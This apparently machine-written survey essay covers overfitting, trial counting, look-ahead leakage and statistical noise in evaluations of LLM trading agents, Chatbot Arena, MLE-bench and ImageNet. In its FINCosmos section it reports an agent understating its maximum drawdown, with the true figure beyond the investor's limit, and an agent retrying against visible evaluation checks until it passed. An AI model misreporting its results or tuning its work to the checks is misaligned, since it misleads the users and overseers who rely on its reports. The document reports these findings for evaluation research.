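For the ETF search, Gencay calculated a PBO of 0.80 from the design period alone and argues that this high value predicted the winner's failure. But the largest search had a PBO of only 0.01, even though its winner's Sharpe ratio fell the most. Gencay acknowledges that the 0.80 is a rough estimate because it is based on only about 20 trials.

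Gencay attributes the PBO of 0.01 to the fact that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its high rank even when its own returns were poor. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues advised against including trials that are bound to fail. In a smaller search of 21 trials, the PBO was 0.11 even though the winner lost money in both the design and held-out periods.

Gencay gives every logged trial its own column in the PBO calculation, whereas Bailey and colleagues would include only the end point of each guided search. The difference matters more if earlier results influenced later proposals. The agent built each of its 100 strategies afresh from a hint, so many of them may be genuine alternatives rather than steps in one search.

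Even with a complete log of the agent's trials, a researcher still has to choose which ones to include when calculating the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). The researcher can report the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) alongside the PBO, and how many of the candidate strategies lost money.

### The models already knew the held-out years

The search never used prices from the held-out period, but the models' training data probably included information about it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page gives 1 June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so 29 of the 48 held-out months came before it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page gives January 2026 as the training data cutoff, after the held-out period ended.

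Gencay's menu keeps later data out of the calculations but can't remove it from the model's memory. The agent chose indicators, not companies or dates, so it had less opportunity than an agent that trades directly to use memorised data. It could still have favoured a style of investing that had done well according to its training data. Because the strategies failed despite this possible advantage, it doesn't undermine the study's negative conclusion, but a success in the same years would have been hard to interpret.

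The stock data have a similar weakness because, apart from eight companies that left the market during the test, the list contains only companies that were still trading when Gencay compiled it. Gencay argues that this makes active strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing. Survivorship bias may also explain some of the winner's decline, because it favours strategies that buy after a fall, and more failed companies are likely to be missing from the earlier design period.

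### What counts as a trial

The number of runs a study reports often doesn't measure the size of its search. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 papers that tested language models on trading. Of these, 23 reported a count of trials without adjusting for it, but in 13 of the 23 the count covered only repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Another seven papers reported a result adjusted for the number of trials. Together with the remaining 10 of the 23, that makes 17 papers (23% of the 75) that disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it.

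Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report a count, and recorded the prediction as wrong. Language models classified the papers, and a program checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the text. The papers come from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang sells research tools in this area and discloses this commercial interest.

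Repeated runs count as extra trials only if the researcher reports the best one. Similar strategies also count, but not as fully independent trials. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulated 500 strategies with no skill and measured how many standard errors the most extreme result was from zero. The average was 3.26 when the strategies were independent and 0.77 when they all moved together and so amounted to a single trial.

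López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number of trials by grouping strategies with similar returns:

1. Calculate the correlation between the returns of every pair of strategies and convert it to a distance, √((1 − correlation) / 2). The distance is 0 for strategies that move together perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.
2. Compare each strategy's distances to all the others, so that two strategies count as similar if they relate to the whole set in the same way.
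3. Try different numbers of groups, with several random starting points for each. Keep the grouping in which strategies are most consistently closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.
4. Regroup the strategies in the weaker groups, and keep the new version if it is better.
5. Combine each group into one portfolio. In the DSR formula, use the number of groups as the number of trials, and the spread of the groups' Sharpe ratios as the spread of the trials.

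López de Prado and Lewis tested the grouping method on artificial data with 20 to 160 strategies and a known number of groups, and it usually found the right number. Strategies from a real search may not separate so neatly. They describe the groups as a stand-in for independent trials, since all the strategies in a search are probably related to some degree.

Grouping can also raise the threshold, because near-copies of a strategy can make the results look less varied than they are. Suppose a log contains 91 near-copies of one strategy, all with a Sharpe ratio of zero, and nine unrelated strategies whose ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Counted separately, the 100 trials have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of about 0.76. Treating the copies as one group leaves ten groups, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.95 and the threshold to about 1.5.

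In Gencay's main search, whether the winner passes depends on how the trials are counted. The 99 valid proposals used only 22 different sets of inputs. With 22 trials instead of 102 and the same spread, the threshold would fall from 1.21 to about 0.93, and the DSR would rise from 0.86 to about 0.96. Strategies with the same inputs can still trade differently, so 22 isn't necessarily the right count. A proper estimate would require the strategies' returns, and the spread would change too. But because the count can affect the DSR this much, readers need to know how the researcher counted.

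The exact number of trials matters less in a large search. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* first deflated its results to account for 545 logged trials, and a further exploratory study brought the log to 1,620. Tripling the count raises the threshold a result must clear by only about a tenth if nothing else changes.

The trial count also has to cover the whole research project. Gencay's searches on the same stocks add up to nearly 300 trials, but Gencay deflates each search's result using only that search's count. This doesn't change the conclusion, because every search failed. If one had succeeded, its winning strategy would have been the best of nearly 300 trials, and its result should have been deflated using that total.

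*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) examines applying the correction during the search instead of afterward. The agent then has to beat a threshold that depends on its own earlier attempts, but that threshold could also become a new target for it to exploit.

### Trials that no log contains

A language model starts its search with ideas from its training text, which mostly describes strategies that someone has already found to work. López de Prado and Lewis make a similar point about Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's well-known models of stock returns. Investors know the specification that Fama and French found best, but not the dozens of alternatives they tried.

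When an agent proposes momentum as its first idea, the log shows one trial. But researchers had tested many other ideas on much of the same market history before momentum became well known, and nobody can count those trials. Testing on data from after both the strategy's publication and the model's training cutoff avoids this problem, because the earlier selection could not have used those data.

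People also introduce hidden trials. Gencay tested trading rules from the author's own production system on a gold fund. The system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 from 2007 to 2016 and −0.12 from 2017 to 2025, while holding gold had a ratio of 1.04 in the later period. Gencay recorded this as a single trial because the rules were fixed before the experiment, but had also backtested the system on another platform. If earlier backtests influenced the rules, the true number of trials was higher than one.

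### A hold-out that opens once

Zhang, who also wrote the audit, built a search system with stricter rules about when the agent's strategies can be tested on held-out data (*Hard to Fool*, 2026). The model can propose strategies only in a fixed format, and an ordinary program then tests them. The system rejects near-duplicates before they use up a trial. Each log entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain of codes.

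The system divides the data into discovery, validation and hold-out periods. At most three strategies from the discovery search go on to validation, where the statistical test becomes stricter as the number of strategies increases. The system writes a permanent receipt before it opens the hold-out, so the hold-out counts as used even if the run fails or crashes.

In one series of searches, the model's thirteenth run produced a rule for selling options that expired the same day. The rule was to sell, on Mondays and Tuesdays, what was in effect insurance against a fall in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, with a limit on the possible loss.

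| | Discovery | Validation | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 – August 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | February – August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule passed eight of the nine tests, but the system rejected it because it lost money in one half of the hold-out period. A researcher who had stopped after validation would have reported a Sharpe ratio above 3. But the hold-out lasted only six months, so the Sharpe ratio measured over it has a standard error of about 1.4. The result gives no good reason to trade the rule, though the true ratio could still be 2.

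When Zhang asked to open the hold-out, the file that defined the rule and its tests was missing, because the system had saved it in a temporary folder. Zhang reconstructed the file and checked that it reproduced the recorded discovery result to six decimal places. A log of scores alone would not have been enough to repeat the test. The system now stores the definition with the log.

The hold-out restriction applies to each strategy separately. Zhang marks the period as used for the rejected rule, but another strategy could still be tested on the same months. If many strategies were each tested once on those months, selection would again inflate the best result.

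Zhang also lists errors that the tests missed at first:

- One options strategy passed every validation test with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its gains in that period came from the rise of the index itself.
- All four rules that passed the discovery stage in a search of 232 used the same signal. Some bought funds after a 20-day rise and others after a 20-day fall, so the signal itself told them nothing. Holding the funds had simply been profitable in that period.
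- The only one of 138 hypotheses about a prediction market to pass used trading volume from the same period that it was trying to predict.

The last error shows that a fixed menu prevents look-ahead leakage only if its designer has checked the timing of every input. A model limited to the menu can't write code that reads future prices, but it can choose an input that already contains them.

Most of the roughly two dozen research campaigns found nothing. Two results passed, including one that stocks with a large share of trading away from public exchanges tend to do worse afterwards. At a 5% error rate, about one false success would be expected from two dozen campaigns, but this result has t-ratios between −3.1 and −5.8, well beyond the 5% threshold. Still, the evidence that the system works comes from its author, who has an interest in such tools, and outsiders must request the full campaign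 records.

### When the agent writes the backtest

In both systems, people wrote the backtesting program. Many general-purpose agents can find data and write a backtest themselves, so they can also introduce errors into the test used to evaluate their work.

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten tasks. A language model played an investor who had a strategy in mind but revealed the details only when asked. The agent had to work out the strategy, find the data online and build a backtest that used no information from after a given date. Programs then checked the dates, confirmed that each trade came after its signal, and recalculated the returns from the agent's list of trades.

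Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code, four agents that can search the web and run programs, each attempted every task three times. A language model without tools did the same, for a total of 150 sessions. None met all the requirements. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but every one of them failed at least one program check:

- In 29 sessions, the agent supplied no list of trades or no prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns.
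- In 15, it used data from after the permitted date or made a trade no later than the signal that prompted it.
- In 15, it delivered a different strategy from the one the investor wanted.

Some sessions had more than one of these problems. In one, the agent reported that its largest loss from a peak was 18.96% and said it had calculated this from its own record of portfolio values. The largest loss in that record was 21.91%, which exceeded the investor's 20% limit.

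The score of zero partly reflects how strict the requirements were. Nearly every session failed two checks on whether the documentation was complete. Without those checks, Cao and colleagues would have accepted two sessions. The agents were also short of time, since 70% of their turns reached the five-minute limit. Two financial experts reviewed 60 of the failed sessions and attributed 53 failures to the agent, four to the evaluation program and three to the simulated investor.

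A language model that graded only the conversation and report would have accepted 17 of the 35 sessions. It agreed closely with the human experts on the aspects it graded, but it couldn't detect errors that appeared only in the underlying data. Language models can also report flaws that don't exist. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave models pairs of backtests that were identical except for one flaw. With an open-ended prompt, their main model reported problems in 93.8% of the correct programs. With a more careful prompt, it raised no false alarms on code and missed no flaws, but a cheaper model given the same prompt still flagged 38 of 48 correct programs.

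Agents can learn to pass the program checks. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it read the evaluation after each attempt. It passed all ten tasks after 506 sessions in total, with a median of 34.5 per task. The feedback didn't reveal the investor's strategy, but the agent retried each task until it passed, so the results don't show how often it would pass a new task on the first attempt.

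## How much data does it take to tell skill from luck, and do live tests supply it?

Researchers usually accept a Sharpe ratio as evidence of skill if its t-ratio, also called the t-statistic, is at least 2. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√years, so dividing the ratio by it gives:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy needs about (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years of data to reach t = 2. With a true ratio of 0.6, that takes about eleven years, as Gencay also calculates. To reach t = 2 in a one-year test, a strategy needs a ratio of 2.

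Even after eleven years, that strategy has only about a 50% chance of passing, because luck lowers the measured ratio as often as it raises it. An 80% chance takes about twice as long:

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Gencay tested a well-known trend rule on 39 exchange-traded funds. The rule returned 55% over nine held-out years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.5. Failing such a test doesn't show that a strategy has no skill.

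A short test can distinguish only a very high Sharpe ratio from luck. The 8.21 that TradingAgents reported for Apple has a t-statistic of about 4, so the test's length alone is not a reason to reject it. Apple's shares fell during the three-month rally to which Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute the agent's high ratios, so the rally can't explain the Apple result.

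These figures are for beating Treasury bills. It can take longer to show that an agent adds something to the market's return. In Wang's benchmark, the alpha of a typical one-year run has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

### Clean periods are short

No language model can be tested on 23 years of history that it couldn't have read about. Wang's data contain just over eight months of trading after GPT-5.6 Luna's February 2026 cutoff, and an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.4 over that period to show skill rather than luck. Adding older data would lengthen the test, but the model may remember those years. Waiting for new data doesn't help much either, because developers will have replaced the model long before the test is over.

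Paleka and colleagues note that the clean period is also shrinking as developers replace their models sooner. If developers start updating models continuously, there may be no clean period left to replay.

Most published tests are short even without this restriction. Xu and colleagues found ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year. A short clean test also covers only recent market conditions. For example, a model with a 2026 cutoff can't be cleanly tested on the 2020 crash.

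### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's rta-bench-1 uses both kinds of period and measures more than the return. Six models traded its three periods, both blind and with real names, in 91 runs in all. The table shows average returns in the blind runs, with beta in brackets:

| Strategy | Blind runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
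| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |
| Trend-following rule | – | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
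| S&P 500 fund | – | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash. Claude Haiku 5.5 made only four trades that year and finished 20 percentage points ahead of the fund.

Holding cash helped less in 2020 because the agents sold and bought at the wrong times. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

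None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, since an alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval may be too narrow, because Wang treated the 18 combinations of model and period as independent, although the six models traded the same three markets.

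In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculated this share from the absolute sizes of the return's parts, so gains and losses don't cancel out. According to Wang, agents trading Chinese stocks in an earlier benchmark, KTD-Fin, also got most of their returns from market and style exposure.

The results for individual trades are similar. Over the five days after each purchase or sale, the agents' choices did 0.10% worse on average than the S&P 500 fund (95% interval −0.30% to +0.09%). After 20 days, the stocks they had bought were ahead of the fund by 1.01%, and those they had sold by 0.94%.

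Random stocks from the same sector did about as well as the agents' choices, both in single decisions and across whole portfolios. On average, the agents' portfolios ranked at the 48th percentile among portfolios that replaced each holding with a random stock from its sector.

The agents did not trade at random, however. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, but the news score in their prompts had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the next five days. When Wang removed the headlines from the runs of two models, returns changed by −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7). This is consistent with the news being useless to these agents, but also with a benefit of up to about three points.

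The trend-following rule made more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. But it was the best of five simple rules that Wang tried in those two periods, and another of the five lost 6.5% in 2026. Nobody could have known beforehand which rule would do best. The rule also benefited from a stock list of today's large companies.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models and left out the vendors' largest ones. Each agent made one model call per decision, without tools, a long memory or private data. The results therefore don't show how a leading model would do if it could research companies for itself.

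### Which extra data help

Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns were 8.7 points apart.

If single runs follow a normal distribution, a typical gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The first and last of six equally good models, each run once, would then typically finish about 12 points apart. Wang ran some models several times, which narrows the expected gap, but a gap of 8.7 points is still weak evidence that the models differ.

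More seeds make such a comparison fairer, but they average out only the randomness in the model's replies, not the luck of which market period was tested. Twenty runs through 2022 would measure quite precisely how an agent does in that year, but an agent that avoids shares would look good in all twenty because shares fell in 2022.

New periods and new markets add information about skill if their returns are not too closely related, and so do more independent decisions. If each decision is a separate bet with an expected gain of 5% of its volatility, an agent needs about 1,600 bets to reach a t-statistic of 2, because (2 / 0.05)² = 1,600. That takes 32 years at 50 bets a year and 19 months at 1,000 a year, so a firm that trades thousands of times a day can demonstrate its skill within months.

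Trades made on the same day are seldom independent, though. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed trades on a platform they run and found that treating each position as independent made their error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, their 6,400 closed positions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. They now treat the trading day as the unit of evidence.

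Testing two versions of an agent on the same trading days gives a more precise comparison from the same amount of data, because much of the market's luck affects both versions and cancels out of the difference. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets, and ran six pairs of tests with and without it. The rule lowered the share of money in stocks in every pair, by 30 points on average. Its effect on returns remained unclear, at −5.6 points with an interval from −19.4 to +4.5. It can take far more runs to show whether a change improves returns than to show that it alters an agent's behaviour.

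A paired comparison also doesn't show whether either version is good. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with an automatic rule that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points (0.21 to 0.57), but none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the positions profitable.

### Why a single contest rewards large bets

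Many benchmarks rank agents by their results over one period. Paleka and colleagues argue that this favours agents whose decisions all depend on one guess. They give an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether a series of later coins will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. One forecaster always gives heads a 67% chance, another always says 33%, and a third admits to not knowing and says 50%. These are their expected scores per coin, where a score closer to zero is better:

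| Forecast for heads | If heads are common | If tails are common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The forecaster who says 50% has the best average score, but with enough coins will almost never win, because one of the other two has guessed the hidden toss correctly. In a test where forecasts are made as of September 2024, the American presidential election has the same effect as the hidden toss. A model that treats one result as certain can get dozens of later political questions right or wrong together.

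The same applies to trading. An agent that puts everything into technology shares may make 100 trades in three months, but if the sector rises, most of those trades will gain together. Such an agent is more likely than a diversified one to finish first, and also more likely to finish last.

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, even where they differed from honest estimates. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do this, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. But even if no model does it deliberately, when many models have different biases, the one whose bias happened to suit the test period will come first.

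Risk-adjusted scores such as the Sharpe ratio correct for part of this, although a large bet that rises steadily still scores well. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different starting dates, so that a single event can't decide all of them. If an agent's success in each period depends on guessing one coin toss, it has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in three periods out of three.

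### Tests in live markets

Live tests avoid the problem of memory. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) let 21 models manage simulated portfolios at real prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. In one test the models divided their money among 15 American stocks and cash, and in the other they bet on ten Polymarket questions, such as whether there would be a recession in 2025.

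| | Stocks | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Models that made money | 21 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Best return | +6.3% (GPT-4.1) | +20.5% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Worst return | +1.8% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) | −57.6% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 2.64 | 2.38 |

GPT-4.1, the best model on stocks, lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost unrelated, and Yu and colleagues conclude that each market needs its own strategy. Luck alone would produce the same pattern. Over 50 days the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so GPT-4.1's 2.64 on stocks has a t-statistic of only 1.2. If 21 independent entrants had no skill, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would still be about 4.3 on average.

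Every model made money on stocks, which suggests a shared exposure to the market, but the results table doesn't include a portfolio that simply held the 15 stocks. The study also reports that models with higher scores on LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, did not trade better. The correlations between LMArena score and return were 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.43 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither figure is strong evidence for or against a link.

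To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Delays lowered returns on Polymarket by about 2%, which suggests the models were reacting to something useful there. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%.

Other live tests have the same basic design. Wang lists AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena, which stream current prices and news to the models, and DeepFund, which runs a live fund. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), even leading models lost money in DeepFund. Nguyen and Pham cite Agent Market Arena as evidence that how an agent is organised affects profits more than which model it uses, but caution that the test covers few kinds of market.

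In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. The prices and trading costs were therefore real, but six accounts in one market provide little evidence of skill.

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena for US stocks that opened on 19 November 2025, where agents trade hourly with $10,000 of simulated money. It calls this a pure assessment of a model's ability to act on market logic. The format excludes hindsight, but the results still depend on luck, and anyone can wait for the ranking and then promote the winner.

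Researchers also can't rerun a live test for later models. *AlphaForgeBench* adds that models can trade very differently from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness, so a single live run is unreliable.

A live test can yield more if researchers examine the decisions as well as the profits. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 models through 3,198 decisions in the Chinese stock market and checked whether the agents reported their trades accurately, had evidence for them and kept them consistent with the account. At least one check failed at 73% of the 1,070 points where an agent traded, most often because the evidence was missing. The failure rate ranged from 52% to 91% across models, and such differences would take far longer to show up reliably in returns.

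### Thousands of agents in production

Barton and colleagues recorded 21 days of trading by one group of agents and 69 days by another, with a gap of almost three months between the two periods, though they describe the record as covering roughly six months.

In the first group, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, users put real money into 3,505 accounts. In each account, an agent based on the model Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies people buy mainly for fun or speculation. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. The rules were harsh, since each trade cost 2.3% and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

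The number of accounts also overstates the amount of evidence, because when thousands of copies of one model make the same bet, the result is closer to one observation than to thousands. On 1 March, for example, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour.

The second group traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and never expire, from 8 June to 15 August 2026. Most of these agents had $10,000 of imaginary money. By 26 July they had lost a total of $217,000, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulation was more lenient than real trading, since it ignored some real costs and closed failing positions later than the exchange would have.

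The agents also did worse than human traders on the same exchange, making money on 41% of their completed trades compared with 50% for the humans. But this comparison covers only four days, and the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost their money and quit.

Choosing the previous period's top-ranked agent was about as good as choosing at random. Agents' rankings in one period had a correlation of 0.02 with their rankings in the next, and a second test found a correlation of 0.07. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

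Small differences in timing could affect results more than the differences that people hoped to measure. Barton and colleagues ran agents with identical instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In a separate check, groups of agents with identical prompts ended about $3,500 apart, so the researchers treat any smaller difference between prompts as noise.

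Researchers running a live test are also tempted to keep checking until the result looks good. The p-value of one result in the study went from 0.007 to 0.19 and then down to 0.03 as data accumulated. Barton and colleagues have retracted three earlier findings, including two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one. They run the platform and have an interest in its success, which makes their report of losses more credible, but outsiders can't check the raw records.

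To compare models under the same conditions, the researchers saved 416 trading situations from seven days and gave each one to three models, including Claude Fable 5. The three models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality, although Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run and one of the others, qwen3.7-plus, cost $8. Seven days is too short to rule out a real difference. Researchers can reuse the saved situations to test later models, but only if those models' training data doesn't include information about those days.

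## Do these lessons hold for agents outside financial markets?

Choosing the best of many attempts inflates any score that depends partly on luck, not only a Sharpe ratio. How much this matters depends on how much scores vary because of luck compared with real differences between candidates.

Trading is a hard case for four reasons. The signal is weak, since even a good strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is smaller than the standard error of a one-year test. There is only one market history, and conditions change over time. Trials can also be so cheap that a program can run thousands. Other tests share some of these features:

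| Test | Luck compared with real differences | Independent evidence | Do conditions change? | Cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading backtest | Large | One market history | Yes | Low |
| Image recognition | Small | Thousands of images | Little | Low |
| Chatbot ranking | Large among similar models | Thousands of votes | Slowly | Low once the model exists |
| Research agents | Large among similar agents | Dozens of tasks | Little | High for a whole agent |
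| Economic forecasts | Large | Dozens of releases | Yes | Low |

### Choosing among private versions of a chatbot

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks chatbots by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better reply. A statistical formula then turns each model's wins and losses into a score, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking and another 16 on a ranking for models that read images. Google tested 10 on the main ranking, and academic laboratories tested none.

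The researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to see how much luck affects scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be, on average, about 22 points above the model's true score.

In practice, the versions a company tests differ from one another. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters, in which case choosing the higher-scoring version would be sensible product development. But the published score would still include some luck, and a company with a single attempt wouldn't have the same choice. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures conflict. One passage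 gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

Through private testing, a company also learns what voters ask for. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model had adapted to the test, like a trading rule tuned to one period. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as the paper discloses.

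### Research agents that pick their own winner

Agents that build machine-learning models also run a search. The benchmark MLE-bench tests them on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent typically spends 24 hours writing and improving programs, then submits the one with the best validation score, which is its accuracy on labelled data kept out of its training. The benchmark scores the submission on hidden test data and checks whether it would have won a medal.

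Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, followed one such agent hour by hour. Its medal rate kept rising throughout the day when judged by validation scores, but on the hidden data it levelled off and then fell slightly. When the researchers let several agents pick their final program by its test score, the agents' medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

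Those 9 to 13 points overstate the harm from overfitting. A program picked for its high test score was also partly lucky, and would probably do worse on a third dataset. Picking by test score would have raised the medal rate even if no agent had overfitted its validation data. *FML-bench* (2025) makes this kind of selection part of its protocol by reporting each agent's best of three runs, chosen by test score. If the runs are equally good, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above a typical one.

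Several of the same researchers later looked for the cause of the decline. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, first reproduced it with agents that evaluated their own programs, often on a different split of the data each time. They then fixed the evaluation. One tenth of the labelled data guided the search, another tenth decided the final choice, and the agents never saw the answers to either. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents beat, over 30 contests with three runs each:

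| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are about four points, so the gaps are much larger than chance would explain. With the fixed evaluation, choosing the final program on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation rather than overfitting, though they expect overfitting could appear when agents have more computing power.

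In backtesting terms, the distinction is small, because a program that wins by drawing an easy split has won by luck, just like the best of 100 worthless trading rules. Giving every program the same data cancels out much of that luck, as in a paired test of trading agents. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from avoiding bugs, such as faulty evaluation code that gave a program a perfect score on any data.

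### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Image recognition is a useful case for checking whether reusing test data is always harmful, because researchers compared their models on the same pictures for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures for two popular tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

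When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new pictures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old pictures corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. If later models had merely adapted to the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the new pictures being slightly harder.

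*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided this difference in difficulty by studying 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle shows participants their scores on a public part of the test data and bases the final ranking on a private part. In most contests the split is random, so a large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting. The researchers found little overfitting, typically under one percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. The exceptions usually had a very small test set or a split that wasn't random. In one, the data came from seven people, with different people in the public and private parts.

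*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey, puts the usual gap between public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores. Some of the exceptions look more like trading. Gaps were much larger in a contest to predict the closing prices of Nasdaq stocks and in one with only about 310 brain scans. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen in June in earlier years. Sales didn't rise as expected in June 2016, and some teams that had left their forecasts alone climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places.

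In the stock and sales contests, the private data came from a later period, so changing conditions could have widened the gap even without overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed six forecasting contests and found no substantial overfitting, although participants had used the same validation data many times. It suggests that participants may have been able to tell from the public leaderboard when they were fitting noise.

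### Do agent tests have the same protection?

ImageNet's size explains much of its resilience. The best model in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 82.9% on the original pictures, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would therefore gain only about 0.6 points from luck, far less than the spread of scores in the study, which ran from 21% to 83%.

Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so testing 1,000 of them amounts to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this as one reason why reusing a test set does little harm, and cites evidence that having many possible answers per question also limits the harm.

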